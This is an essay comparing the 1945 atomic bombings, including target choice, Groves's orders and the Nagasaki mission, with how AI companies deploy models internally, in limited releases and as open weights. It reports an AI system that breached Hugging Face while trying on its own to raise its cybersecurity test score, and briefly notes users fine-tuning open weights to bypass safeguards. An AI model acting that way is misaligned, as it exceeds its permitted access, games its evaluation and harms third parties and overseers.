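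A model at that stage is roughly where the bomb was on the evening of 16 July 1945, after the Trinity test, though it is harder to say when a model is finished. Trinity had a clear result, whereas an AI company chooses its own tests and pass marks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies apply these unevenly. Some treat a dangerous capability as a reason not to release the model, others as a signal to add safeguards.

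From there a model can go into service in several ways, and a developer need not use all of them:

| Step | Who decides | What the developer can undo | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finished | The developer | Everything, by leaving the model unused | Few people, unless the model does damage during tests |
| Internal deployment: the developer uses the model for its own work | The developer | Access, but not work the model has already done | The developer first, then people its later products affect |
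| Limited release: selected outside users | The developer, sometimes after government tests | Access, but not harm already done | Those users and the people they deal with |
| General release: any customer or member of the public | The developer, sometimes after government tests | Access, but not harm already done | Users, and many people who never chose to use the model |
| Open weights: anyone can download the model | The developer | Nothing | Potentially anyone |
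| Military use | The armed forces, on terms the developer accepts or disputes | Future access, but not an attack | Enemy forces and civilians |

Internal deployment is the hardest of these to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies using "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. A company may also give a model access that no customer gets, such as permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Internal use doesn't lead to the user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage that follow an outside release, so most of what regulators know about it comes from the company. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that mention internal use but leave key words such as "extensively" undefined.

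*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety group Apollo Research, includes a legal review of more than twenty texts. In most of them "deploy" could include internal use, but governance of internal use appeared to be absent. Ziosi and colleagues write that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about outside releases. If companies put models into service by default anywhere, they probably do so internally, where there is also the least evidence.

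Outsiders become involved at the limited release. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, were both releasing models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The US government may be involved by then too. In early June, Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) described an executive order from President Donald Trump that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch.

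In practice the government's influence may be greater than that. The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, warns that nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Users can also bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further or writing prompts that defeat them.

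The bomb went through fewer steps than an AI deployment does. It was tested, ordered into use, held for good weather and flown to the target. The attack could be called off until the bomb left the aircraft, but nobody could undo it afterward, and the people it harmed had no say in it. There was no equivalent of internal deployment, because a bomb does no work for the people who build it. Of the steps in AI deployment, only publishing the weights and carrying out a military attack are as final as dropping the bomb.

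### How the differences affect the comparison

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that a bomb has one function, while a general-purpose model can write software, summarise documents and generate images, and most of its users mean no harm. The purpose of dropping the bomb was to destroy a city, whereas deploying a model creates some chance of harm along with the benefits. The decision to deploy is also less clear-cut than the decision to use the bomb, because a company may want to allow most uses and forbid a few. However, a general release does resemble an order that covered later bombs as well as the first, in that it permits many uses that nobody has examined one by one.

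The effects also arrive at different speeds. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that the bomb's impact was instant and visible to all, while technologies with broad applications, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. AI may never have a single decisive day, so it is harder to say when somebody should have stopped to ask whether to go ahead.

Releasing a model earns money and helps its users, and withholding it forgoes both. Withholding the bomb would also have done harm, if Newman is right about how many people were dying in Asia with every week of delay. But because AI has everyday benefits, a company that weighed everything carefully would still release most of its models, so a quick release is poor evidence of thoughtlessness. Truman's case raises the same difficulty, since he would probably have approved the bomb's use if anyone had asked him.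 This weakens the comparison, or at least makes it harder to prove.

The atomic bombings were over in three days, while AI developers release new models every few months. Repetition gives a company the chance to learn from its mistakes, much as Truman stopped the third bomb after seeing what the first had done. It also makes releases routine, and people seldom reconsider routine decisions. Kwon and Casper describe a more extreme version inside companies, where staff can keep changing a model with no release date to make anyone ask whether to go ahead. On balance I think repeated releases strengthen the comparison, and they also provide more cases for checking it.

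Developers can withdraw most access to their models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it, replace it or shut it off, and Ziosi and colleagues include recalling a model among the steps a developer should take if the risk is still unacceptable after other safeguards. This weakens the comparison with using a weapon for most releases, although shutting off a model does not reverse a cyberattack it has already helped with. The comparison is much stronger for open weights. In one respect they are even harder to contain than a bomb, because people can keep copying and altering them indefinitely, whereas a bomb explodes once.

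The US government built the atomic bomb, owned it, and in 1945 ordered its use in a war it was fighting. Private companies build today's frontier AI models, and military use requires a company and a government to agree, which they may not do. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, after months of failed negotiations, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from military contracts.

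The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

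A military may need a private company's cooperation to use an AI system, but the War Department didn't need any company's permission to use the bomb in 1945. This difference weakens the comparison for military use. It matters less for ordinary releases, where the company that builds a system also judges whether it is ready, much as Groves oversaw the building of the bomb and drafted the order to use it.

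Unlike a bomb in storage, an AI model can cause harm before anyone deploys it, a difference that the steps above do not capture well. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) describes an AI system that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying on its own to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The Modern War Institute essay argues that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit its makers. This weakens the comparison, because a careful decision about deployment would come too late to prevent harm that occurs before deployment.

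### What scholars use the comparison for

Many researchers know about these differences and make the comparison anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Researchers usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies could cause harm on a large scale, came out of scientific breakthroughs, and have civilian and military uses. They also list differences. AI is software, it develops faster, private industry leads it, and inspectors would find it hard to monitor. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

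Hatz's central finding is that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even if the two aren't closely similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for thinking about rivalry between states. It makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because officials in the 1940s discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. It also shows what is unlikely to work. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most analyses find that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Hatz counts this as a lesson of the analogy, even though it comes from a difference between the two technologies.

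This is a reasonable defence of the analogy, but Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so people who thought the comparison worthless were less likely to be in the sample. The finding also doesn't extend to claims about causes. A concept borrowed from nuclear strategy can be helpful even if AI companies behave nothing like the Manhattan Project, but a claim that the same force pushed both the bomb and an AI model into use needs evidence of that force in both cases. The early-history studies that Hatz describes mostly concern the years before Trinity or the postwar attempts at international control, rather than the three weeks between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima.

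Ord discusses how the bomb came to be used, but is careful about drawing lessons from it. Ord writes that developing a world-changing technology is a complex and partly random process that might not turn out the same way twice, even under the same conditions. Readers should treat the history "not as a map" but as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land." Even so, in a list of influential people, Ord writes that Truman "decided to use the bomb on Japan". Many historians now doubt that claim, and any lesson drawn from 1945 depends on some account of what happened.

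### The same history, for opposite ends

In October 2025, The Nation's defence correspondent used the atomic bomb to argue against AI deregulation in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, 2025). Klare defines an "Oppenheimer moment" as one when senior officials release a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or first adopting rigorous safeguards. He argues that the leaders of Los Alamos did this in the summer of 1945, although Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for the bomb, and that Trump did it in July 2025 by publishing a plan to remove obstacles to AI development.

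Klare's parallel has some problems. Oppenheimer had no authority over the use of the bomb. Trump's plan was about building future models, whereas the bomb was already finished when the order to use it went out. Trump has also since asked companies to let the government test their models before release, which is hard to reconcile with Klare's description of a president removing all restraints.

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) has almost the same title but argues for nearly the opposite. It appeared on the website of the investment firm a16z in March 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Torenberg imagines Truman in 1945 taking a call from Oppenheimer, who runs a private company called McBombalds that sells fast food and weapons. The company has two atomic bombs but will not let the government drop them on Japanese cities. It instead offers a public demonstration,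 or a bomb that disarms itself over populated areas, while keeping an unrestricted arsenal for itself.

Torenberg grants that the right response is not obvious, but argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, anyone who objects to the government wielding it has to explain why somebody else deserves that power. The firm, an investment adviser, has an interest in the answer because its funds own stakes in companies, and government policy towards AI developers can change what such stakes are worth.

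The story of McBombalds raises a fair question about who should control a powerful technology, but it leaves out the most important difference between a bomb and a model, which is that a model has many more uses. A company that won't let the army bomb a city is withholding nearly everything a bomb is good for. Anthropic objected to two uses of AI out of many, and said that AI was not yet reliable enough for one of them, autonomous weapons. Torenberg also puts the casualty projections for invading Japan in the millions, far above the planners' own figure. The essay treats the remaining choice as "only whom to entrust" with using such weapons, and so neglects the question of whether to use them, as the discussion in 1945 did.

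Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, used the comparison to argue for a coordinated slowdown, which neither Klare nor Torenberg had proposed. According to Axios, he likened a future "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

A parallel between 1945 and an AI deployment should count as support for the three arguments only if there is evidence that the same mechanism was at work in both. The Manhattan Project and frontier AI both cost enormous sums, for example, but this is evidence of a sunk-cost effect only if somebody went ahead because of money already spent. A short interval before release matters only if it kept people from considering something they would otherwise have considered. Good evidence would be a document or testimony from the time, or a similar case in which the mechanism was absent and the outcome was different.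 The parallel fails if a company would have released its model even without the mechanism, because the release was worth making.

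## Momentum: how earlier choices narrow later ones

Momentum is one mechanism that could have led to the bomb's use without anyone deciding to use it. Earlier technical and organisational choices make one later course easy and its alternatives difficult. The idea comes from Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied the growth of electric power. He counted people and institutions as parts of a technological system, so an electricity system included banks, regulators and engineering schools as well as power stations. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his description of a mass of machines, businesses and agencies that "have a perceptible rate of growth or velocity." Hughes thought it took something as large as a war to change such a system's direction.

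He did not think the system ran itself, however. In a 1987 essay, excerpted in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, he wrote that technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum." He added that their mass comes especially from the organisations and people with an interest in them.

Momentum differs from technological determinism, which Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, described as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. He rejected determinism, partly because of what he had learned about London's electricity. Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities and ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single, cheaper system. British engineers were as well trained as American ones and could buy the same equipment, but Parliament had protected the authority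 of local governments, some with medieval boundaries, which kept the utilities small. A determinist might say that the discovery of fission led to Hiroshima, but explaining the bombing by momentum requires naming the choices in between and showing how each one restricted the next.

Path dependence is closer to momentum. According to *Momentum*, an unsigned page on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's website, a choice is path-dependent when it changes its surroundings so much that nobody can go back to the rejected alternative. After Americans chose private cars, they built distant suburbs and dismantled their public transport, and the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served well no longer exist. Sovacool and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms, but path dependence concerns the options people have lost, while momentum also includes the people still pushing in the chosen direction.

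At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb once a promising design appeared, and he said it had been the same with the atomic bomb. That attraction is a motive for building something, which is different from momentum. Momentum can also constrain people who never felt the attraction, as it may have constrained Stimson.

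### How Los Alamos designed a bomb for cities

The best evidence of momentum in the Manhattan Project comes from the choice of targets. In *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, Malloy (2007) found that the first people to discuss targets had ships and naval bases in mind, and that engineering decisions at Los Alamos apparently started the shift to cities.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists whose work helped start the Allied bomb programme, wrote in March 1940 that the weapon would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They suggested setting it off underwater near a naval base. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the Manhattan Project, also favoured a naval target, but for a different reason. One general proposed Tokyo, but the consensus was for the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific harbour base, because a bomb that failed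 to explode there would sink too deep for easy salvage. Officials in Washington then hardly discussed targets again until the spring of 1945.

That left the matter to the engineers. William Parsons, a Navy captain, ran the Ordnance Division at Los Alamos, which had to turn the physicists' calculations into a weapon that an aircraft could deliver. By November 1943 his staff were working on five designs, some to explode in the air and others underwater, and had a pond for experiments. According to the calculations, an underwater bomb would work better against ships. It might damage them up to two miles away, though perhaps only 300 yards in shallow water. The blast from an explosion in the air would be "of negligible usefulness against ships."

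In late December Oppenheimer told Parsons that the division was pursuing too many designs and should postpone the underwater bomb, which was harder to engineer. Parsons objected, and in early January he was still asking for an expert in hydrodynamics, but he soon gave in. Apparently nobody consulted senior officials in Washington. They wanted a working bomb as soon as possible, and one that exploded in the air was the quickest to build.

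The preference for cities followed largely from how that kind of bomb works. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that his team planned to set off the bomb at the height that would damage the most "dwellings and factories" beyond repair. A blast at that height destroys light buildings over a wide area but does much less damage to bunkers, armoured vehicles or warships. The bomber also had to fly at about 30,000 feet to escape the explosion, and Parsons doubted that the air force could hit small targets from that altitude. The air force made up for misses with ordinary bombs by sending more aircraft, but Los Alamos would produce only a few atomic bombs, each enormously expensive. A Japanese city was easy to find from the air, and even a badly aimed bomb would destroy much of it.

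Some people at Los Alamos objected. Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies, asked in May 1944 whether the best use of the first bomb might be a demonstration in more or less uninhabited territory. In September Parsons complained to Groves about "tender souls" and reported a proposal to explode the bomb in an American desert in front of foreign observers. He thought the observers would be disappointed because, unlike a spot "one thousand feet over Times Square," a desert had no people and only sample buildings. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that he agreed completely with Parsons. By December the only question Parsons still considered open was which Japanese city to attack first.

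Officials in Washington had chances to notice what the bomb's design implied. Parsons kept Groves informed, and Conant visited the laboratory in the summer of 1944 and heard damage estimates that implied an attack on a city. That September, Bush and Conant tried and failed to interest Stimson in a demonstration. Malloy thinks that Stimson and Marshall either missed the design's implications or assumed they could return to the question later, and he finds no conspiracy to hide anything.

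The Target Committee started from the laboratory's assumptions. On 27 April 1945 it decided to look for large urban areas at least three miles across. In May it ruled out any small, strictly military target unless it stood inside a larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed. At their last meeting, on 28 May, the members agreed not to aim at industrial districts. The most important war plants in Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata were on the outskirts, where light buildings were fewer and a stray bomb might explode outside the city.

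Stimson and Marshall did not know about these recommendations when they discussed targets on 29 May. Stimson had already told Truman, on 16 May, that the rules about sparing civilians should apply as far as possible to new weapons. On 25 May one of his aides drafted a statement saying that the United States would choose "a military target like a naval base if possible." Marshall also wanted to begin with a naval installation. The Military Policy Committee had wanted roughly the same thing two years earlier, but Los Alamos had abandoned the engineering for it in early 1944. On 31 May Stimson accepted a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as the target.

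Malloy thinks the type of weapon was perhaps the most important limit on that discussion. He infers this from the order of events, because the minutes do not record why Stimson gave way. Stimson's own explanation, in his 1947 article, was that the bomb had to shock Japan's rulers. But the engineers had settled on cities by late 1944, and the Interim Committee met without an expert on Japan. Oppenheimer later admitted, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The timing also weakens the view that firebombing led to the choice of cities, since American airmen turned to deliberate area bombing only in late 1944 and early 1945. The raids on Tokyo probably made the choice easier to accept, and so did Groves, who apparently let Stimson keep believing that the crew would aim at a factory.

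Commanders could aim the finished bomb at military targets as well as at a city's houses. On 13 June Marshall told Groves that he preferred Kokura, which had an arsenal with 36 major buildings, and the arsenal was the aiming point for the second mission until smoke hid it. At Nagasaki the planned aiming point was a residential district downtown, but clouds forced the crew to pick another. The bomb exploded between two large war plants, which is one reason it killed fewer people than the weaker Hiroshima bomb. Marshall then returned to the idea of saving later bombs for Japanese troops and fortifications in an invasion. Against many military targets, though, commanders would have wasted much of the bomb's blast. They wasted very little of it at Hiroshima, where the explosion devastated the centre and left the main war plants on the edge of the city largely untouched.

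### Why the work went on after Germany's defeat

If a project has momentum, we would expect people to keep working on it after their original reason has gone. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists first worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one, a fear that turned out to be mistaken. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and two days later the Target Committee was discussing Japanese cities as targets.

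Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the team, told him that the Germans had given up trying to make a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and was gone by the end of December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so any colleagues who shared his doubts had no example to follow.

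In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some of these scientists thought the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Robert Wilson, who led one of the physics divisions, said decades later that the idea of walking out when Germany surrendered had not occurred to him at the time, and that he could not understand why he hadn't done it.

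Wilson's memory of carrying on with the work without reconsidering it fits momentum well, but much of Rotblat's list does not. People who stayed to shorten the war against Japan had found a new reason, and in May 1945 it was a serious one. The officials who ran the project needed a new purpose less, because in 1943 the Military Policy Committee had chosen Japan over Germany as the first target. Its members worried that the Germans could use anything they learned from the attack for a bomb programme of their own. The loss of the original purpose therefore affected the scientists more than the officials. The project arguably outlived its first purpose, but this alone is weak evidence that momentum kept it going.

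### Does momentum explain anything?

A sceptic could say that "momentum" only means that nobody changed course. The unsigned page on Feenberg's website describes the American car industry as heading for disaster under "its own unstoppable momentum" because it was committed to large vehicles. If we say a company has momentum whenever it carries on, and too little whenever it changes course, the word can't help us predict which it will do. An essay in The Society Pages says that Hughes's label has its problems, but the essay does at least name money invested in factories and emotions invested in careers as possible causes of the resistance to change.

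There is a good reply to this objection if the term "momentum" comes with a prediction about which options become harder to take, and when. An option should become harder when people stop developing the hardware or skills it needs, while options that need only an order should stay easy. The history of the bomb fits this fairly well. In December 1943, an underwater bomb would have taken some of the Los Alamos engineers' time. By June 1945, it would have meant restarting, in the middle of a war, work that had stopped about a year and a half earlier, and none of the men who wanted a naval target seem to have proposed it. Stimson managed to remove Kyoto from the target list, which required no new engineering. A demonstration was somewhere in between, because it needed no new bomb design but would have used up one of very few bombs.

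The same test shows that momentum explains little about why the bomb was used at all. Holding it back would have required no engineering, and Truman could have stopped the bombing on 5 August as easily as he did on 10 August. The bomb's design helps to explain why it was first used against a city and why officials who disliked this accepted it. I don't think the design can explain why they used the bomb rather than storing it, except in one indirect way. The engineers had removed the milder uses, so anyone with doubts about civilian deaths faced a harder choice, between attacking a city and asking the president to hold back the weapon entirely.

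### Locked in, but not used

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, examines how an extremely dangerous technology gets adopted and then becomes so hard to give up. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. The failure in the title is that people were not persuaded in time to treat the bomb this way.

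The article's explanation has two parts. The first is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology is easiest to control when it is new and nobody yet knows its effects. By the time people understand the effects, they have arranged too much around the technology to control it easily. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some called for world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances depended on nuclear weapons.

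The second part concerns risk. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence ever failed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deterrence has a one per cent chance of failing each year. The risk is then about four per cent over a leader's four years in office and about 63 per cent over a century. Each generation gets the benefit of deterrence and leaves most of the danger to later ones, so each has a reason to keep the weapons a little longer. The article predicts the same pattern with climate engineering, and possibly with AI. A government that cooled the planet artificially would be tempted to put off cutting emissions.

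This account is more precise than most talk of momentum because it identifies who benefits from delay and who is harmed by it. But it explains why countries keep nuclear weapons, not why they would use them. This kind of lock-in has lasted for eighty years without leading to the use of a single weapon. If anything, the article shows that commitment to having a technology doesn't require commitment to using it, which matters for any comparison with AI. A company that has become dependent on an AI model is already using it, because a model does no work until somebody runs it, whereas a nuclear weapon can deter without being launched.

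### Momentum in AI development

An AI developer also makes early choices that restrict what it can do with a finished model. What a model learns in the main phase of training is hard to remove afterwards. If a company later worries about its model's knowledge of viruses, for example, it may have to choose between safeguards that some users will get round and an expensive new training run. The people who chose the training data months earlier may not have been thinking about release, just as Oppenheimer was thinking about his engineers' workload when he postponed the underwater bomb.

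Someone who objects late to deploying an AI model has more options than Stimson had. A company can refuse certain requests, admit only selected customers or keep the model for its own staff, without building anything like a new weapon. It can also keep selling its previous model while it decides. These measures have real drawbacks, but few are comparable to redesigning a bomb in wartime. Once a company has released a model's weights, however, it can no longer restrict the model's use in these ways.

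Companies can also make launch plans before they decide whether to release a product. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for their model GPT-4o, and had invited staff to a launch party, before safety testing began. Some of the people involved said they had felt pressed to finish the tests in time. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, and after testing it rated the model safe enough to release under its own rules. This is good evidence that the plan assumed a release before anyone had the test results, but it doesn't show that the plan determined the decision, because nobody knows whether OpenAI would have moved the date after a bad result. Malloy can point to senior officials, such as Stimson, who wanted a different outcome and could no longer get it, but there is no such person in the GPT-4o case.

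Momentum is more likely in internal deployment, because AI companies' engineers and researchers rely on AI in their own work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported using its model Claude in about 60 per cent of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Models have improved greatly since then. The figures are the staff's own estimates and cover models that customers could already use, so they are evidence of dependence on AI tools in general rather than on a model the company might still have held back.

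Suppose engineers start using a new model as soon as training ends and build their tests and schedules around it. If somebody asks a month later whether the company should be using it internally, stopping will disrupt a lot of work, and some of what the model has written will already be in the company's software, possibly including the code for training its successor. The company may therefore have effectively made the decision before anyone considers it. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities at least puts a delay between training and that use. Internal dependence creates much less pressure for general release. A company that already benefits from a model in its own research can, in principle, keep it from customers for longer, and may gain an advantage over rivals by doing so.

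Once customers have a model, their habits also make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days after complaints. This resembles what Hughes described in electricity systems, where much of the momentum comes from people outside the engineering team. The complaints came more than a year after GPT-4o's release, though, so they can explain why a model stays in service but not why it went into service. Spending on data centres may push companies to find uses for their models earlier, but that argument is about money already spent rather than design.

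On this evidence, the parallel is moderately strong for internal deployment and weak for general release. In both the bomb project and AI development, technical staff make choices that later limit the people in charge, often unintentionally. At Los Alamos, those choices removed the option that Stimson and Marshall wanted, and declassified memoranda show when this happened to within a few weeks. No comparable record has yet emerged of an AI executive who asked for a narrower release and learned that earlier choices had ruled it out, but developers rarely publish the internal papers that would contain one. Such a record would strengthen the parallel considerably, as would evidence that a company wanted to take a new model away from its own researchers and found that it could not.

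## Bureaucratic commitment: committees, orders and dissent

Nothing in the bomb's design required anyone to drop it, and Truman could have stopped the bombing with one message. To explain why he sent none before Hiroshima, we have to look at the organisation around him. Bureaucratic commitment is an organisation's attachment to a course of action through its mission, routines, existing orders and the careers of its staff. A committed organisation carries on until someone with enough authority stops it, and its routines make that unlikely.

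The idea owes most to the American political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The usual way treats a government as a single person choosing the best means to an end. Allison's organisational-process model treats a government's actions as mostly the output of large organisations following standard procedures. Moscow wanted the missiles kept secret, but Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their sites as they did at home and didn't camouflage them, so American analysts recognised them in aerial photographs. In his governmental-politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials who each see the problem from their own post. The result then depends heavily on who writes the first draft and who takes part in the discussion.

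The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that bureaucratic models understate leaders' responsibility. Presidents appoint the heads of agencies and choose which matters to attend to, so when an agency acts on its own, it is often because the president allowed it. This objection applies to Truman, so a bureaucratic explanation of the bomb's use needs evidence from 1945 that answers it.

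Momentum and bureaucratic commitment can look alike from outside, but they block alternatives differently. Momentum limits which options have been built. Stimson could not have had an underwater bomb in June 1945 because nobody had made one. Commitment can block even an option that requires no hardware, such as a pause after Hiroshima, because the air force had orders to continue. Personal ambition is a third explanation. Groves wanted the bomb to succeed and wanted credit for it, and another general might have wanted neither. If bureaucratic commitment was at work, officials without that personal stake should have moved the plan along too.

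### One order for any number of bombs

General Carl Spaatz, who was taking command of the strategic air forces in the Pacific, did not want to drop an atomic bomb on spoken instructions alone, so he asked for a written order. Groves then drafted the order of 25 July, which has four short paragraphs, and Handy (1945) signed it.

The first instruction to Spaatz's airmen was to drop the "first special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather after about 3 August allowed the crew to see the target. The second was to drop additional bombs on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", with no minimum interval and no requirement to wait for a Japanese reply. Washington would send further instructions only for cities not on the list. This was a standing authorisation, a single permission that covers later acts without a new decision.

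The third paragraph reserved all discussion of the weapon to the Secretary of War and the president. Commanders had to get specific clearance from Washington for any news story, although they could drop the next atomic bomb without new permission.

The order mentions the president only in its third paragraph. The fourth names the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff as the authority for the attack. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* adds that Truman "of course" provided the ultimate authorisation. He certainly had the power to countermand the order, but the text does not record his approval, so historians can still disagree about whether he saw it.

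Groves had expected for some time to use several bombs. In *Why Nagasaki?* (2013), Wellerstein quotes an exchange between Groves and Oppenheimer from the week after the Trinity test. Oppenheimer had suggested taking apart the uranium bomb and using its 64 kilograms of uranium to make about half a dozen implosion bombs. Groves refused on 19 July, citing "factors beyond our control." He wrote that it was necessary to drop the first bomb of each type, and probably a second plutonium bomb, "in accordance with our original plan." The change may have been technically attractive, but it would have caused a delay, and Groves treated the schedule as fixed for anyone in his position.

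Wellerstein draws on Michael Gordin's work to argue that historians should ask why the atomic bombing stopped, rather than why the Americans dropped a second bomb. The planners never thought in terms of two bombs. The order distinguishes only between a first bomb and additional ones, and Groves and his staff treated repeated bombing as the normal course. Groves later claimed that he had believed since December 1944 that two bombs would end the war, but this fits poorly with his letter of 19 July, which allowed for as many as three plutonium bombs besides the uranium one.

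### How the crew came to bomb Nagasaki

The order left the date of the second attack to the people preparing it. The team on Tinian, the Pacific island where the bombers were based, had planned it for 11 August. On 7 August William Parsons and Norman Ramsey, who had come out from Los Alamos with the bomb, found they could be ready a day early. Colonel Paul Tibbets, who commanded the bomber group, wished they could save two days, because forecasters expected good weather on 9 August and then five bad days. The scientists agreed to try but warned that the rush made success less certain.

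The attack on Nagasaki came two days sooner than planned because of a weather forecast. The order allowed this because it told the airmen to drop each bomb as soon as it was ready. Nobody on Tinian was required to ask whether the Japanese government had had time to respond to Hiroshima, and there is no sign that anyone asked Truman about the new date.

Major Charles Sweeney took off before dawn on 9 August in the bomber Bockscar. A faulty pump had left about 600 gallons of fuel unusable. He then circled off southern Japan for more than half an hour, waiting for a third aircraft that never joined him. Over Kokura, smoke and haze hid the arsenal, and after three bombing runs he turned for Nagasaki with enough fuel for only one attempt there.

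Clouds covered most of Nagasaki as well. The order required visual bombing, but Sweeney and Commander Frederick Ashworth, the naval officer in charge of the weapon, agreed to aim by radar rather than carry the bomb away and perhaps drop it in the sea. At the last moment the bombardier reported a gap in the clouds and released the bomb by sight, well to the north-west of the planned aiming point. Sweeney landed on Okinawa almost out of fuel.

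By then two officers in an aircraft had been ready to set aside the one condition that the order placed on the attack. They were under great pressure, and their reasoning was sensible if the bomb had to be used that day. But it shows how much of the working decision was now being made far from Washington. Barton Bernstein, whom Wellerstein quotes, considers the second bomb "almost certainly unnecessary" whatever one thinks of the first. Others dispute this. The officials who might have considered on 8 August whether a second bomb was needed had given their permission two weeks earlier, before either bomb was dropped.

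### What Groves kept from his superiors

Superiors can stop a plan only if they know about it. When Stimson asked to see the Target Committee's recommendations on 30 May, Groves tried to delay, saying he would rather discuss them with Marshall first. Malloy thinks Stimson's objections that morning went beyond Kyoto. Groves's memo, written straight after the meeting, reported that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto." An air force general who passed on the news wrote only that Groves's targets "have been disapproved," without mentioning Kyoto. Yet the other two targets, Hiroshima and Niigata, were both in the July order. If Malloy is right, the two most senior men in the department objected broadly, but only Kyoto was removed.

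Groves was present when the Interim Committee settled on a war plant as the target. He knew, or was in a position to know, that his own Target Committee had just decided to disregard industrial areas and leave the aiming points open. He did not correct Stimson or Conant, then or later. Airmen on Tinian chose the aiming points for the bomb's effect on the city as a whole.

Malloy also blames Stimson, who he thinks was deceiving himself when he treated a factory among workers' homes as a mainly military target. Malloy repeatedly uses the word "apparently" when describing what Groves withheld, and the minutes are too brief to prove intent. It is clearer that Groves had no routine duty to report the difference. The Target Committee answered to him and the Interim Committee to Stimson, and nobody compared their conclusions.

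Secrecy could have the same effect even when nobody misled anyone. On 29 May Stimson met State Department officials who wanted to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. He agreed in substance but advised waiting. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was "awkward" because some of those present did not know about the bomb, "the real feature which would govern the whole situation." Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, could record the grounds for delay only as "certain military reasons, not divulged." Stimson meant to return to the matter before the bomb was used. In the meantime he and his colleagues settled how to use it without having agreed what terms would count as victory. Secrecy rules meant to keep the project from the enemy had separated those who knew about surrender terms from those who knew about the weapon.

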